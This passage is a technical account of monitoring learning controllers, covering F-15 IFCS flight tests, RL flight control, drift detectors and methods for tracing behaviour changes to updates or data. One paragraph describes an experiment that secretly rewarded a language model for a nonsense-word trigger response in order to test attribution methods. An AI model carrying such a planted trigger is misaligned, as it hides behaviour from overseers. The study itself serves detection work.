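1 − 2 Σᵢ αᵢ K(z, xᵢ) + Σᵢⱼ αᵢ αⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ) ≤ R²

where the weights αᵢ add up to 1. Most of them are zero, and only points on the boundary have any influence.

Suppose the normal data consist of two readings, 0 and 2, each with a weight of ½. If s is 2, R² is 0.32. A new reading of 1 scores 0.13 and is normal, while a reading of 4 scores 1.30 and is novel. If s is 1, R² is 0.49 and the reading of 1 scores 0.77, so the method now classifies a value midway between two normal readings as novel. An engineer therefore has to test s on normal flights outside the training data.

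Liu and colleagues simulated two failures, each beginning at frame 100 of a 200-frame run. In one, the left stabilator, a movable horizontal tail surface that controls both pitch and roll, jammed at 3 degrees. In the other, the aircraft lost half of its right aileron, a wing surface that controls roll. The novelty score jumped at the failure in both runs and rose higher for the aileron loss, which was the more serious damage.

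However, one 40-second run covers very little of what an F-15 does. A boundary drawn around it could also flag a healthy aircraft at an unfamiliar speed or altitude. A detector for real use needs normal data from the whole range of flight, but the time needed to find the boundary grows with the cube of the number of points, n. Liu (2005), in *Validating a neural network-based online adaptive system*, reduced this to n^(3/2) log n by dividing the data into parts and combining the results. For 800 points, ignoring constant factors, this cuts the number of steps from 512 million to about 150,000.

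### Separating transients from failures

A gust or a noisy sensor can also briefly produce novel data. If the network learns from such data, it will correct for a condition that has already passed. Liu, Cukic and colleagues therefore used the novelty detector to filter the learning network's input (*Monitoring techniques for an online neuro-adaptive controller*, 2006). The detector separates these transients from failures by how novel the data are and how long the novelty lasts, and keeps the transients out of the network.

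For example, an engineer might set the monitor to declare a failure after 20 moderately novel frames in a row, but after only 3 extremely novel ones. At 20 frames a second, this takes 1 second and 0.15 seconds. A longer wait filters out more gusts but delays the network's response to real damage. Neither limit is safe in every case, because turbulence can last longer than a second and a loose connection can fail for only a few frames at a time.

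In the 2006 work, the researchers also monitored the network on more than one time scale, because it could learn in two ways. When it learned from each new data point, they used fast measures of whether learning was settling. When it learned from a stored batch, they calculated a validity index, a confidence score for each output. Liu found the index effective at indicating poor fits where data were sparse or the network had not learned enough.

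### Measures of whether learning has settled

The fast measures come from the theory of Lyapunov functions. A Lyapunov function V measures how far a system is from a settled state. It is zero in that state, positive everywhere else nearby, and never rises from one step to the next:

V(next state) − V(current state) ≤ 0

The energy of a ball rolling to rest in a bowl is one such function. An engineer who finds one for a system has proved that the system will stay near its settled state if it starts close enough.

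Liu and colleagues call their four measures "Lyapunov-like" because a network that learns in flight keeps receiving new data, which can make the measures rise again. The measures compare distances within the network with distances in the data it is learning, and each responds to a different part of the learning process. They let an engineer check four graphs instead of several dozen.

Before either failure, the four measures showed only slight learning activity. They spiked at frame 100. With the jammed stabilator, they returned close to zero within about 50 frames, or 2.5 seconds, but they took longer with the damaged aileron. Liu and colleagues warn that confidence in the network's output should be very low during the spike, because the network has not yet adapted to the new data.

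Such a spike marks intense learning, and its disappearance marks the end of that learning, but neither shows whether the network has learned the right thing. Suppose, as a simplified case, that a network has to learn a number that jumps from 0 to 1, and that it closes a tenth of the remaining gap in each frame. The gap jumps to 1, falls to 0.9 and then 0.81, and is about 0.005 after 50 frames. If the number jumped only because a sensor broke, and the true value is still 0, the gap follows the same curve while the network learns the false value.

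Liu and colleagues leave that judgement to an engineer, who has to decide whether the response to a failure is adequate. *Stability monitoring and analysis of online learning neural networks* (Yerramalla, 2005) likewise treats stable learning as a "heuristic measure of correctness", or rule of thumb. Yerramalla also developed a way to predict, from the size of a disturbance, how many learning cycles the network needs to settle again. An engineer could use this prediction as a deadline. If the measures are still high after that, something other than ordinary learning may be happening.

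### Confidence intervals on the output

For the second design, Gupta, Guenther and colleagues built a tool that puts a confidence interval around the network's output. It uses Bayesian statistics, which give each weight a probability distribution instead of a single value. The uncertainty in the weights then determines the uncertainty in the output. If the weights are independent, for instance,

variance of U = b₁²σ₁² + b₂²σ₂² + …

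where σ is the standard deviation of each weight. Suppose one weight has a standard deviation of 0.1 and an input of 1, and another has 0.5 and an input of 2. The variance is 0.01 + 1 = 1.01, so a 95 percent interval extends about 2 either side of the output. Nearly all of that comes from the second weight, which the data have not pinned down (the condition that also allows parameter drift).

Gupta and colleagues simulated a failure of the canards, the small control surfaces in front of the wings. The interval was narrow before the failure, widened sharply after it, and narrowed again as the pilot kept moving the stick and the network learned. The stick movements also made the failure apparent. In smooth, steady flight, the same failure might have stayed hidden for longer.

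A narrow interval is more informative than a settled weight because it reflects how much the data have constrained the output. But it only describes uncertainty within the statistical model. If a broken sensor gives consistent readings, the interval can narrow around the wrong value.

### The floating limiter

The flight team relied on more direct protection. The network ran on a single computer with no backup. *Verification and Validation of Adaptive and Intelligent Systems with Flight Test Results* (Burken and Larson, 2009) explains that the engineers assumed the network's commands could run away at any time. A runaway command would swing a control surface rapidly to one side and hold it there. The pilots accepted a jolt of no more than 2 g vertically or 0.5 g sideways, where 1 g is the acceleration due to gravity.

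An older monitor switched the network off when a measurement, such as the aircraft's acceleration, left its permitted range. In a simulated pitch runaway, it switched the network off at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried the acceleration to about 10.5 g. In a simulated roll runaway, it never switched the network off, because the sideways acceleration stayed just within its limit.

The engineers therefore added a floating limiter, which checks the network's commands before the aircraft has time to respond. Larson and colleagues describe how it works:

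1. When the pilot engages the network, the limiter places a window, with an upper and a lower edge, around each of its three commands (roll, pitch and yaw).
2. The window keeps moving to centre itself on the command, but no faster than a set drift rate.
3. Inside the window, the command can change as fast as the actuators can move the control surfaces.
4. If the command keeps going in one direction, it catches up with the edge. The limiter then holds it to the drift rate, starts a persistence counter and signals the network to stop learning.
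5. If the counter reaches its limit, the flight computer disconnects the network and returns to conventional control, which serves as the fallback controller. The change takes one second, to avoid a jolt.

The limiter also disconnects the network if a command reaches a fixed outer limit.

The drift rate had to suit three situations. Before a failure, the network has little to correct, so the window can move slowly. During the 3 seconds after a failure, the window must move faster to let the network adapt. After that, it must still move fast enough for the network to keep compensating for the damage. The table gives the settings for a stabilator stuck at its normal trimmed position.

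| Setting | Roll | Pitch | Yaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window size (deg/s²) | 200 | 52 | 0.10 |
| Drift rate before a failure (deg/s³) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.01 |
| Drift rate during the transition (deg/s³) | 150 | 50 | 0.03 |
| Drift rate after the transition (deg/s³) | 500 | 90 | 0.01 |
| Persistence limit (seconds) | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Outer limit (deg/s²) | 775 | 300 | 0.2 |

Before a failure, a pitch command held at the edge of its window can grow by 1.0 × 0.10 = 0.1 deg/s² before the computer disconnects the network. After the transition, it can grow by 90 × 0.10 = 9 deg/s². The flight computer could switch between these rates because the team had created the failure and knew its type and size. After real damage, some other part of the system would have to identify the failure first.

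In the simulated pitch runaway, the limiter kept the peak acceleration to about 2.3 g, compared with 10.5 g under the older monitor. The engineers tuned the limiter by simulating a runaway starting at every half-second of each manoeuvre, which gave 40 simulations for a 20-second manoeuvre. They generally did not fly a test condition if any of these simulations loaded part of the airframe beyond 80 percent of its design limit. A separate monitor modelled the loads at 40 places on the aircraft and disconnected the network if any load exceeded its limit.

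This kind of protection has drawbacks. Pilots could not pull the stick back faster than the window could drift. In some simulations with the largest failures, the limiter disconnected the network within a few frames of engagement, although this did not happen in runs that used recorded inputs from human pilots. Burken and Larson report that the limiter disconnected the network 14 times in the flight programme. They do not say how many of these events followed a real fault or how many hours the network flew, so the number doesn't give a false-alarm rate.

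The limiter also cannot detect whether the network's corrections are harmful. It stops commands that move too far in one direction too quickly. A harmful correction can pass if it builds up slowly or swings back and forth inside the window.

### What the project could prove about stability

A mathematical proof of stability would have reduced the need for some of this protection, but the project's engineers gave differing accounts of whether they had one. Larson and colleagues write that a Lyapunov proof guarantees "boundedness of the tracking error and network weights", and Burken and colleagues repeat the statement. In slides from April 2009, however, Burken and Larson report that the project had tried to prove stability by Lyapunov methods for its safety case and that the result was "not conclusive". Burken and Larson also co-wrote the paper that reports the guarantee.

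They don't explain the difference, but both statements can be true. The guarantee comes from earlier theoretical work on this type of controller. Such a proof may not cover features added on the aircraft, including a delay of four or five computing cycles between the network and the flight computer. A proof about the learning rule also doesn't cover a computer fault that corrupts the commands.

Boundedness is a weak property in any case. It means the error will never exceed some limit, but that limit may be larger than a pilot can tolerate. Even an aircraft that rocks from side to side indefinitely has a bounded error. Burken and Larson conclude that the project assured safety by limiting the size of the network's commands.

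### Settled weights and poor handling

Flights of the second design began in early 2006. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) describes tests in which two pilots held formation with another aircraft while the computer froze the left stabilator. The pilots rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, from 1 (excellent) to 10 (loss of control).

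In a typical run, the weights became fairly constant about a minute after the failure. The network made the aircraft more responsive in pitch, and in one case it reduced unwanted rolling by about 30 percent. But in two of the six tests with learning switched on, one pilot experienced a pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's responses fall out of step and keep the aircraft rocking. The pilot rated roll control at 7 in both tests, after rating the handling at 4 and 3 for the same failures without learning.

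Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the problem by putting the final weights into a simplified model of the aircraft and changing them one at a time. In the case they examined, the main cause was a weight of 0.33 that fed roll commands into the pitch correction. Setting it to zero restored a normal roll response but lost some of the benefit in pitch. Changing a weight in the roll network from −0.15 to −0.5 worked better and had no apparent drawback.

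The network never made that change because of a dead zone, a threshold below which errors don't trigger learning. The engineers had set the thresholds at 120 percent of the errors they saw in a healthy aircraft, to stop the network from constantly adapting to small errors. The roll errors stayed below the threshold even during the oscillation, so the weight didn't change. Another weight, in the pitch network, stopped changing because it had reached its permitted limit. On a graph, both weights would look much like one that had settled at its best value.

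An engineer watching only the weights would have seen learning finish normally, even though the pilot was struggling to keep the wings level. This is stronger evidence than the simulated spikes of what measures of settling can miss, although it comes from the second design and the four Lyapunov-like measures were built for the first.

Burken and colleagues found another fault in the choice of inputs. One input came from the conventional error correction, which used the same error as the learning signal Z. This input and Z usually had the same sign, so the product Z × B was usually positive and pushed the weight in one direction. The computing delay made this worse by causing errors that the network could not remove, so the weight kept growing and made the controller respond more strongly. The stronger response led to oscillations, which produced more error and made the weight grow faster.

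The team replaced that input, made the dead zones smaller and simpler, slowed learning during large manoeuvres and made every weight decay slightly at each step. With the stabilator frozen at its trimmed position, the average rating for precise formation flying was 4 without learning, 5 with the original network and 3 with the improved one. In rolling manoeuvres, the largest error in roll rate was about 14 degrees a second without learning and 7 with the improved network. Burken and colleagues caution that a definitive rating would need more data.

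The pilots also learned during the trial. One pilot's rating for precise flying with the frozen stabilator improved from 5 on the first attempt to 3 on a later one, with the network switched off both times. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes noticed that pilots had begun to move the stick diagonally without realising it, which cancelled some of the unwanted roll and may also have changed what the network learned. Part of any improvement over the baseline may therefore come from the person using the controller, so engineers should repeat the baseline test at the end of a trial as well as at the start.

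### Later flights with reinforcement learning

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) and Delft University of Technology have since flown a controller that starts each trial with no knowledge of the aircraft. Konatala, Milz and colleagues (2024), in *Flight Testing Reinforcement-Learning-Based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws on CS-25-Class Aircraft*, describe the tests on a Cessna Citation II, a small business jet. For about the first 20 seconds, the computer moves the control surfaces in a set pattern and learns a simple model of how the aircraft responds. The controller then uses the model to estimate the combined total of future tracking errors and control movements, and adjusts its policy to reduce that total. The computer adds a small regular movement to its commands so that the data remain informative.

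The team ran 21 trials in November 2022 and August 2023 and marked five as failures. In two of these, the learned model had the wrong signs, and in one of those the controller's commands were also reversed. A monitor could catch this kind of error before the controller acts, because the controller has a small number of parameters with a physical meaning and engineers know which way an aircraft should pitch when its elevator moves. All five failures came in the first ten trials, when the controller learned in separate stages and then stopped. The next eleven, in which it learned continuously, all succeeded, but the team had also been improving the test procedure, so continuous learning may not fully explain the improvement.

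Konatala and colleagues also compared the parameters the controller learned with the landing gear down and with the flaps, which change the wing's lift, at different settings, using the Euclidean distance between the sets of parameters. They used two flights in the normal configuration to see how much the parameters varied when the configuration stayed the same. The policy parameters differed most between normal flight and flight with the flaps fully extended to 40 degrees, as expected if the controller was adapting to the aircraft. The parameters describing the effect of the control surfaces varied too much for a clear comparison.

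A further 15 trials followed in December 2023. *Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control* (Konatala, Müller and colleagues, 2024) reports that in six of them the pilots moved the flaps or landing gear while the controller was learning. The controller passed all four trials that involved only the landing gear or a 15-degree flap setting. In one of these, the aircraft followed its roll commands as before while the parameters kept changing. The controller failed both trials in which the flaps moved on to 40 degrees.

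Engineers watched selected data from the controller in real time during the flights. A computer generated the commands the controller followed, so the trials did not test how a pilot and the controller would affect each other, an interaction that had caused trouble on the F-15. The team had also not yet tested the controller in turbulence or with a failed engine.

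## Finding what caused the change

An alarm shows that the system is behaving differently, but learning is only one possible reason. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) identifies five parts of a controller's interaction with the world that can change without any learning, and treats updates to the policy's parameters separately. The table gives an example of each kind of change for the warehouse vehicle, with a check an engineer could make.

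| What changed | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Starting situations | Shifts begin at a new loading dock | Compare logged starting positions |
| Observations | Dust covers the camera | Compare readings with measured distances |
| Implementation of the policy | A new processor rounds numbers differently | Run the same learned state on both processors |
| Dynamics (how the world responds to actions) | A new floor is more slippery | Compare stopping distances at the same speed and brake command |
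| Reward | Someone adds a bonus for speed | Recalculate the reward for logged events |
| Learned policy | Updates have altered the parameters | Run the baseline and current policies on the same inputs |

### Replaying the same inputs

The quickest check is to feed the same logged inputs, including any short-term memory, to frozen copies of the baseline and current policies. If both copies give the same action probabilities, learning has not changed the controller's decisions in those situations, and engineers should look for another cause. They should also compare the current copy's action probabilities with those the live controller logged at the time. If the two differ even though the learned state is the same, that suggests a software or hardware cause.

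Replay can also separate the effect of new inputs from the effect of learning. Suppose the baseline brakes hard on 2 percent of the inputs logged before release and 5 percent of this month's inputs, while the current policy brakes hard on 9 percent of this month's inputs. The new inputs account for 3 points of the 7-point increase, and learning accounts for the other 4.

A replay, like a shadow run, covers only the situations that the policy in control reached, so engineers should also replay the baseline's own log. Neither log shows whether a different choice would have turned out better.

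### Comparing both policies in both conditions

To compare results, engineers have to run both policies under both the old and new conditions. Suppose the warehouse has a new, more slippery floor, and a delivery counts as successful if it arrives on time without an emergency stop. The success rates below are illustrative.

| | Old floor | New floor |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline policy | 92% | 78% |
| Learned policy | 85% | 90% |

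The live success rate was 92 percent at release and is 90 percent now. This small drop combines two larger effects, since the new floor would have lowered the baseline's rate by 14 points and learning raised the rate on that floor by 12. Learning also lowered the rate on the old floor by 7 points, perhaps because a vehicle that brakes early for a slippery surface is often late on a dry one. The live rate can't show that loss while no vehicle uses the old floor. If the company resurfaces only some aisles, the learned policy will do better overall than the baseline as long as fewer than 63 percent of deliveries use the old floor.

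How much of the 2-point fall is attributed to each cause depends on the order of the calculation. Changing the floor first gives −14 for the floor and +12 for learning. Changing the policy first gives −7 for learning and +5 for the floor. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) divides a change in a model's performance among the data distributions that shifted. It uses Shapley values, which average over every order and here give −4.5 for the floor and +2.5 for learning. These add up to the total fall, but they don't show that learning raised the success rate by 12 points on the new floor and lowered it by 7 on the old one, so engineers should report all four success rates.

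Small trials can't support these comparisons. With 1,000 deliveries for each of the four rates, the 95 percent margin of error on the gain or the loss is about 3 percentage points. With 100 deliveries each, it is 9 or 10 points, so a 7-point loss could be due to chance.

Only two of the four rates come from ordinary operation, the baseline's on the old floor and the learned policy's on the new one. To measure the baseline's rate on the new floor, engineers have to put the baseline back in control, which may be unsafe. The old floor may now exist only in a simulator, in which case the learned policy's rate there has to be simulated. Engineers should first check that the simulator reproduces the two rates they have observed. If it gives the baseline 97 percent on the old floor instead of 92, its figure for the learned policy there is doubtful too. A simulator that passes this check may still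 be wrong in situations that did not arise in service under either policy.

### Detecting a change in the environment

Other methods look for environment change directly in the operating data. *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments* (2025) starts from the probability of a trajectory:

P(trajectory) = P(s₀) × π(a₀ | s₀) × P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

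If the starting situations and the policy π stay fixed, a change in the trajectories must come from the dynamics. *Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures* (2025) uses this reasoning to detect changed dynamics from the sequence of states an agent visits. Detection is harder when the policy chooses actions partly at random, because the sequence then varies even when the dynamics stay the same. If the policy is learning, the trajectories can change even though the dynamics have not.

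A detector for a learning controller should therefore take each action as given and check only whether its result is as expected. Gardille and Ahmad (2023), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via OOD Dynamics Detection in Autonomous Driving System*, published an early method of this kind. They trained a neural network to predict the next state from the current state and action, and assumed that its errors average zero in the training environment. A t-test then checks whether recent errors lean in one direction:

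t = average error / (standard deviation / √T)

where T is the number of recent steps. For example, suppose the errors in predicted distance have a standard deviation of 0.2 metres and a new fault shifts their average by 0.06 metres. The value of t is 1.5 after 25 steps and 2.1 after 50, just above the 2.0 needed for a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. Because some situations are harder to predict than others, a second network estimates the standard deviation for each situation.

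The detector was tested on emergency braking in CARLA, a driving simulator. One test increased the car's acceleration by 10 percent, which made the trained controller sometimes hit the obstacle. The other added heavy rain at sunset, which made the vision system overestimate the distance. The detector's AUC, the chance that it scores a changed case above an unchanged one, was 0.82 for the acceleration and 0.93 for the rain. It needed more than 50 steps, or 5 seconds, to detect a change, which is a long time in emergency braking. An alarm from this detector also doesn't show whether the car's dynamics changed, as in the acceleration test, or only its observations, as in the rain test.

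Two environment changes can hide each other. Wibowo and colleagues describe an agent that starts on the left 70 percent of the time and has an accurate camera. Later it starts on the left only 30 percent of the time, but somebody has also mirrored the camera, so the agent still observes "left" 70 percent of the time. The change may become visible only when the agent moves and the image moves the wrong way. Wibowo and colleagues consider it an open problem to identify an unknown source of change from operating data.

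### A robot that detects changes and retrains itself

A world model is a learned model that predicts the results of actions. Some controllers train their policy largely on a world model's predictions. Domberg and Schildbach (2026), in *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, used such a model to detect changes and start new learning. They built their method on DreamerV3, an existing algorithm that learns a world model and a policy together. It works as follows:

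1. Train the world model and policy until their performance levels off, then stop learning.
2. While the robot works, predict its observations and rewards for the next 15 steps.
3. When those steps have passed, calculate the average absolute error for each observed variable and for the reward.
4. Average the errors of all observed variables to get one observation error.
5. If the observation error or the reward error is more than three standard deviations from its rolling average, start training the world model and policy again, using only data from after the change.
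6. Stop when the reward, the prediction errors and the training measures have settled.

The reward error shows whether a change affects the task, while the observation error can reveal a change before the reward does. The training measures include the world model's loss and how much the policy is still improving. Domberg and Schildbach check several measures, since the policy may seem to have settled only because the world model has not yet learned about the new situation.

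The method was tested on three robots. In a simulation of a two-legged walker, the gear ratio of a random joint was halved. The walker lost its balance, the system detected the change quickly, and most measures were returning to their earlier values within 10,000 steps, or two minutes of simulated time. Over ten runs, the average reward ended slightly lower than before because the walker still tripped occasionally.

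The second robot was a simulated ANYmal, a four-legged machine. After the speed of the three motors in its right hind leg was cut to a third, its walk took an average of about 5,000 steps, or four minutes, to become stable again in nine runs. In another run the measures never settled and the system ended the attempt.

The third was a real one-tenth-scale model car, which they first trained for 10 million steps in simulation. On the real track, the observation error rose immediately and the car crashed. Its driving became stable after about 10,000 steps, or eight minutes, and training ended after about 40,000, when the reward was close to its level in simulation. They then put socks on the rear wheels to reduce their grip. The reward fell by about 20 percent and the car sometimes spun, until it learned to drive a little slower.

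The socks barely changed the average observation error, although the error in the car's turning speed rose sharply. Averaging can hide such a change. If 20 variables usually have equal errors and one error triples, the average rises by only 10 percent. In an earlier study, *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (2025), Domberg and Schildbach found that the pattern of errors across variables gives a clue to the cause. When they altered the elbow joint of a simulated arm, the largest error was in the elbow's rotation, while changes such as stronger gravity often produced small errors in many variables. They caution that a prediction error shows that something is abnormal, but not what caused it or whether it matters.

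The three-standard-deviation rule also needs testing for false alarms. If readings were independent and normally distributed, an unchanged system would cross the limit about once every 370 readings, or every 19 seconds at the car's 20 steps a second.

In these tests the policy was fixed until the alarm, so learning could not have caused the alarm. In a controller that learns all the time, the error may also rise because the new policy has taken the machine into unfamiliar situations. Engineers can keep a frozen copy of the baseline's world model and check its errors only for situations and actions that the baseline record covers. If those errors rise, that suggests the environment has changed. The robots' recovery shows only how well the learned policy does in the new conditions. Domberg and Schildbach deliberately did not try to preserve old skills, so performance in the old conditions may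 have fallen.

Detection is harder while the world model is still learning, because its errors change as it learns. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2023) describes a detector that flagged every new observation early in training. Yang (2026), in *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, applied CUSUM to the world model's loss and compared each value with a rolling average of recent ones. On a simulated walker, the test raised an alarm 200 to 1,000 frames after gravity doubled, in three runs with no earlier false alarm. Like other rolling references, this average would probably miss slow wear.

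Yang also found that the best response depends on the size of the change. When gravity doubled, an agent that discarded most of its old data eventually scored 459 on average, compared with 256 for one that kept it. When gravity rose by half, the agent that kept its data recovered to about 900, compared with about 716 for the one that discarded most of it.

### When the policy changes the environment

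A policy can change the conditions it works in, but the two-by-two comparison treats policy and conditions as separate causes. Suppose the learned policy sends vehicles through a packing area to save time, and the packers move their tables out of the way, blocking the route that the baseline used. If engineers now test the baseline, it does badly partly because of a change the learned policy caused, so the comparison overstates the gain from learning.

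*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) models this by letting both the rewards and the dynamics depend on the deployed policy. Repeated retraining can then reach a stable policy, which is the best policy for the environment it has produced. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that a stable policy may not be the best available, because a different policy would have produced a different environment. In the warehouse, the learned policy could be the best one for the tables' current positions but still perform worse than the baseline did with the tables in their old places.

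The environment may also take time to respond to a change of policy. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) models conditions that depend on their own past as well as on the current policy. If the packers take a month to rearrange their tables, a one-week trial of the baseline will mostly measure the conditions left by the learned policy. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (2023) gives the example of a robot that can run or walk, and whose walking also gets worse if it has mostly been running. A forecast based on records from that period would show how walking declines when the robot mostly runs, rather than when it mostly walks.

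To help find out whether the learned policy caused a change, engineers can leave the baseline in control of several randomly chosen areas from the day of release and keep vehicles from crossing between areas. If conditions change only where the learned policy operates, the policy is the likely cause.

### Tracing the change to an update

Once engineers know that learning changed a decision, they can search the saved checkpoints for the update that changed it. Suppose the baseline brakes for a certain obstacle, the current policy doesn't, and there are 1,024 updates between them. The engineers test the version halfway between the two. If it still brakes, they search the later half of the updates, and otherwise the earlier half. Ten tests, each halving the range, are enough to find an update that changed the decision. If the decision has switched back and forth, as the preferred actions of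 game-playing agents often do, the search finds only one of the switches. If a rate rose slowly from 2 to 6 percent, there may be no single update that caused the rise.

Engineers can also restore one part of the learned state to its baseline values and leave the rest as it is. If late braking returns to 2 percent when they restore one layer of the network, but stays at 6 percent when they restore any other, the new behaviour depends on what that layer learned. To find out when the change happened, they can then put each saved version of that layer into the current controller. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes used a similar method for the F-15, changing one weight at a time in a model of the aircraft.

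This test can miss a cause when two parts have learned the same thing. The next table gives an illustrative case.

| Part | Late braking with this part restored | Late braking with only this part's learning kept |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle detection | 6% | 2% |
| Speed estimate | 6% | 6% |
| Braking layer | 6% | 6% |

The changes learned by either the speed estimate or the braking layer are enough on their own to cause late braking, so the controller still brakes late when parts are restored to their earlier versions one at a time. Keeping the learned changes in one part at a time and restoring everything else reveals both causes.

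Liao, Bao and Cao (2026), in *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention*, found this pattern in an image-recognition model whose accuracy rose from 13.6 to 98.5 percent after training on financial charts. Restoring one group of attention-layer weights to their values before this training left accuracy at 98.5 percent, yet applying only that group's updates recovered 81 percent of the improvement. Applying only the feed-forward layers' updates recovered 99 percent, and restoring those layers lowered accuracy by just 1.4 percentage points.

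Two changes may cause a failure only in combination. *Yesterday, my program worked. Today, it does not. Why?* (Zeller, 1999) describes a search method for ordinary software that handles this. It splits the changes into two halves and tests each alone. If neither half causes the failure, it searches one half while keeping the other in place, then does the reverse. In one case it found the single change responsible among 178,000 altered lines within a few hours. Some combinations of changes don't produce a working program, so the method allows for inconclusive tests, and Zeller suggests keeping related changes together. Neural networks need the same precautions, because a restored layer may not work with later layers that have adapted to its replacement.

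If an agent learns by storing experience, engineers can test whether its memory caused a change by removing the memory and keeping everything else fixed. *Does a Self-Learning Migration Agent Learn?* (Grynets, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) did this with an agent that translates database code. Memory raised the agent's agreement with reference answers by 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1. But 72 percent of the test items shared their reference answer with a training example. On the 103 items that did not, the gain was 0.002, too small to distinguish from zero. The memory caused the improvement, but mostly by supplying answers the agent had already stored.

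### Tracing an update to its data

An investigator may also want to know which experiences led to the controller's new behaviour. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) estimates how individual records affect the policy update in one round of learning. *RL-IF* (2026) extends this to several rounds, because a record can affect both later updates and the data the controller later collects.

A simple way to test whether a record caused the change is to repeat the learning from the same log without it. Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, proves that this test can be wrong even about whether the record helped or harmed. Suppose a learner tries the worse of two options and gets no reward. If the later data stay fixed, removing that result may seem to improve the final policy. But the lack of reward led the learner to try the better option, so a learner that ignored it and then collected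 its own data would do worse. The difference between repeating the learning from the log and letting the learner collect new data shrinks with the square of the learning rate, provided the policy keeps trying every option. Using the same log may therefore be good enough for a controller that learns in small steps.

Many faster methods compare the parameter change that a record would produce with the change associated with the new behaviour. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, tested several of these methods on a language model after secretly rewarding it for answering one nonsense word with another. They identified the responsible training steps more than four times as often as chance. However, a control that ranked steps by update size alone, without using any information about the behaviour, did about as well.

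Retraining gave clearer evidence. In a closely matched experiment, removing the secretly rewarded responses and training again reduced the behaviour by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs. Removing the same number of other responses had no effect in any run. An investigator can use the same control, and should repeat the retraining with several seeds, because three runs with identical settings in Nautiyal's main experiment produced the behaviour in 100, 40 and 70 percent of tests.

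## Classifying a change as a new behaviour

Once engineers know that learning has changed a controller's decisions, they have to work out what kind of change it is. A warehouse vehicle that brakes late three times as often as before is still doing something the baseline did, so engineers can study the baseline's late stops. If the vehicle has started pushing boxes aside with its bumper, they may have no earlier examples to study.

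### Five kinds of change

| Kind of change | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Same behaviour at a new rate | Late braking rises from 2 to 6 percent of approaches | Compare its rate in the baseline record with its rate now |
| Old behaviour in a new situation | The vehicle creeps along empty aisles, as it used to do only near people | Compare its rate in each type of situation |
| Lost behaviour | The vehicle no longer sounds its horn at blind corners | Count the blind corners it has passed in silence |
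| New combination of old actions | The vehicle brakes, reverses and turns, in an order it never used before | Search the baseline record for the sequence |
| Pattern absent from the baseline record | The vehicle pushes boxes aside | Measure how far the movement is from everything in the record |

A new combination or a previously absent pattern counts as a new behaviour. Changes of rate, changes of situation and losses do not, but they can be just as dangerous, for example if a vehicle goes silent at blind corners. One update can cause several kinds of change, such as when the vehicle stops waiting for people to move boxes and starts pushing the boxes itself.

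The sequential tests described earlier can detect a change in the rate of one behaviour. Engineers can compare many rates at once with the method in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018). The paper divides recordings of agents playing capture the flag, a team video game, into two-second segments and sorts these into 32 clusters, such as following a teammate or camping at the opponents' base. It counts how often each cluster occurs over thousands of games. The resulting histogram summarises the agent's behaviour, and it changed throughout training.

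When an old behaviour appears in a new situation, engineers should replay that situation to the baseline to see whether it does the same. Some controllers reuse old behaviours in new situations by design. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Reichhuber and Tomforde, 2022) describes a rule-based learner that can add a response only after it has been tested in a simulator. If no rule covers the current situation, the learner copies the rule for the most similar situation and widens the copy's conditions to fit. It then uses an old response, possibly in a situation where nobody has tried it.

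A behaviour can also seem lost because it was always rare. If the baseline sounded its horn at one blind corner in 50, the chance that it would pass 150 blind corners without sounding it is 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 5 percent. Engineers need to count blind corners rather than days, because a vehicle that has met none has had no reason to use its horn.

A new sequence of familiar actions is weak evidence of learning if it appears only once. Twenty actions can form 8,000 sequences of three, and even a long baseline record will lack many of them by chance. A new sequence that keeps recurring is much stronger evidence.

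### Sorting recordings into behaviours

Most of these tests require a list of the behaviours in the baseline record. Engineers can write the list by hand, but they will leave out anything they didn't think of. Clustering, which groups similar recordings automatically, can produce a list without labels:

1. Cut the baseline's trajectories into segments, either of fixed length or around events such as an approach to a crossing.
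2. Describe each segment by a few numbers, called features. Engineers can choose them, or a neural network can learn them.
3. Group the baseline segments into clusters with similar features.
4. Set a distance limit, using baseline segments held back from the clustering. For example, choose a limit that one in 1,000 of them exceeds.
5. Describe segments from the deployed controller in the same way, and flag any that lie beyond the limit from every cluster.
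6. Group the flagged segments and watch recordings from each group.

Suppose the baseline vehicle makes two kinds of stop. In gentle stops it brakes at about 1 m/s² and halts 1.5 metres from the obstacle, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for each feature. In hard stops it brakes at about 3 m/s² and halts 0.8 metres away, with standard deviations of 0.4 and 0.1. Engineers can measure a segment's distance from a cluster by

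d = √(z₁² + z₂²)

where z₁ and z₂ are the numbers of standard deviations between the segment and the cluster's average. If the features are independent and normally distributed, about one baseline segment in 1,000 lies more than 3.7 from the centre of its own cluster. After some weeks of learning, the vehicle brakes at 3 m/s² and halts 0.3 metres from an obstacle. This segment is 5 from the hard stops and 11.7 from the gentle ones, so the detector flags it.

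One flagged segment is weak evidence of a new behaviour, because an unchanged vehicle making 50 approaches a shift would produce a false flag about every 20 shifts. Several similar flagged segments deserve more attention, so the method groups them before anyone watches the recordings.

### How features decide what can be new

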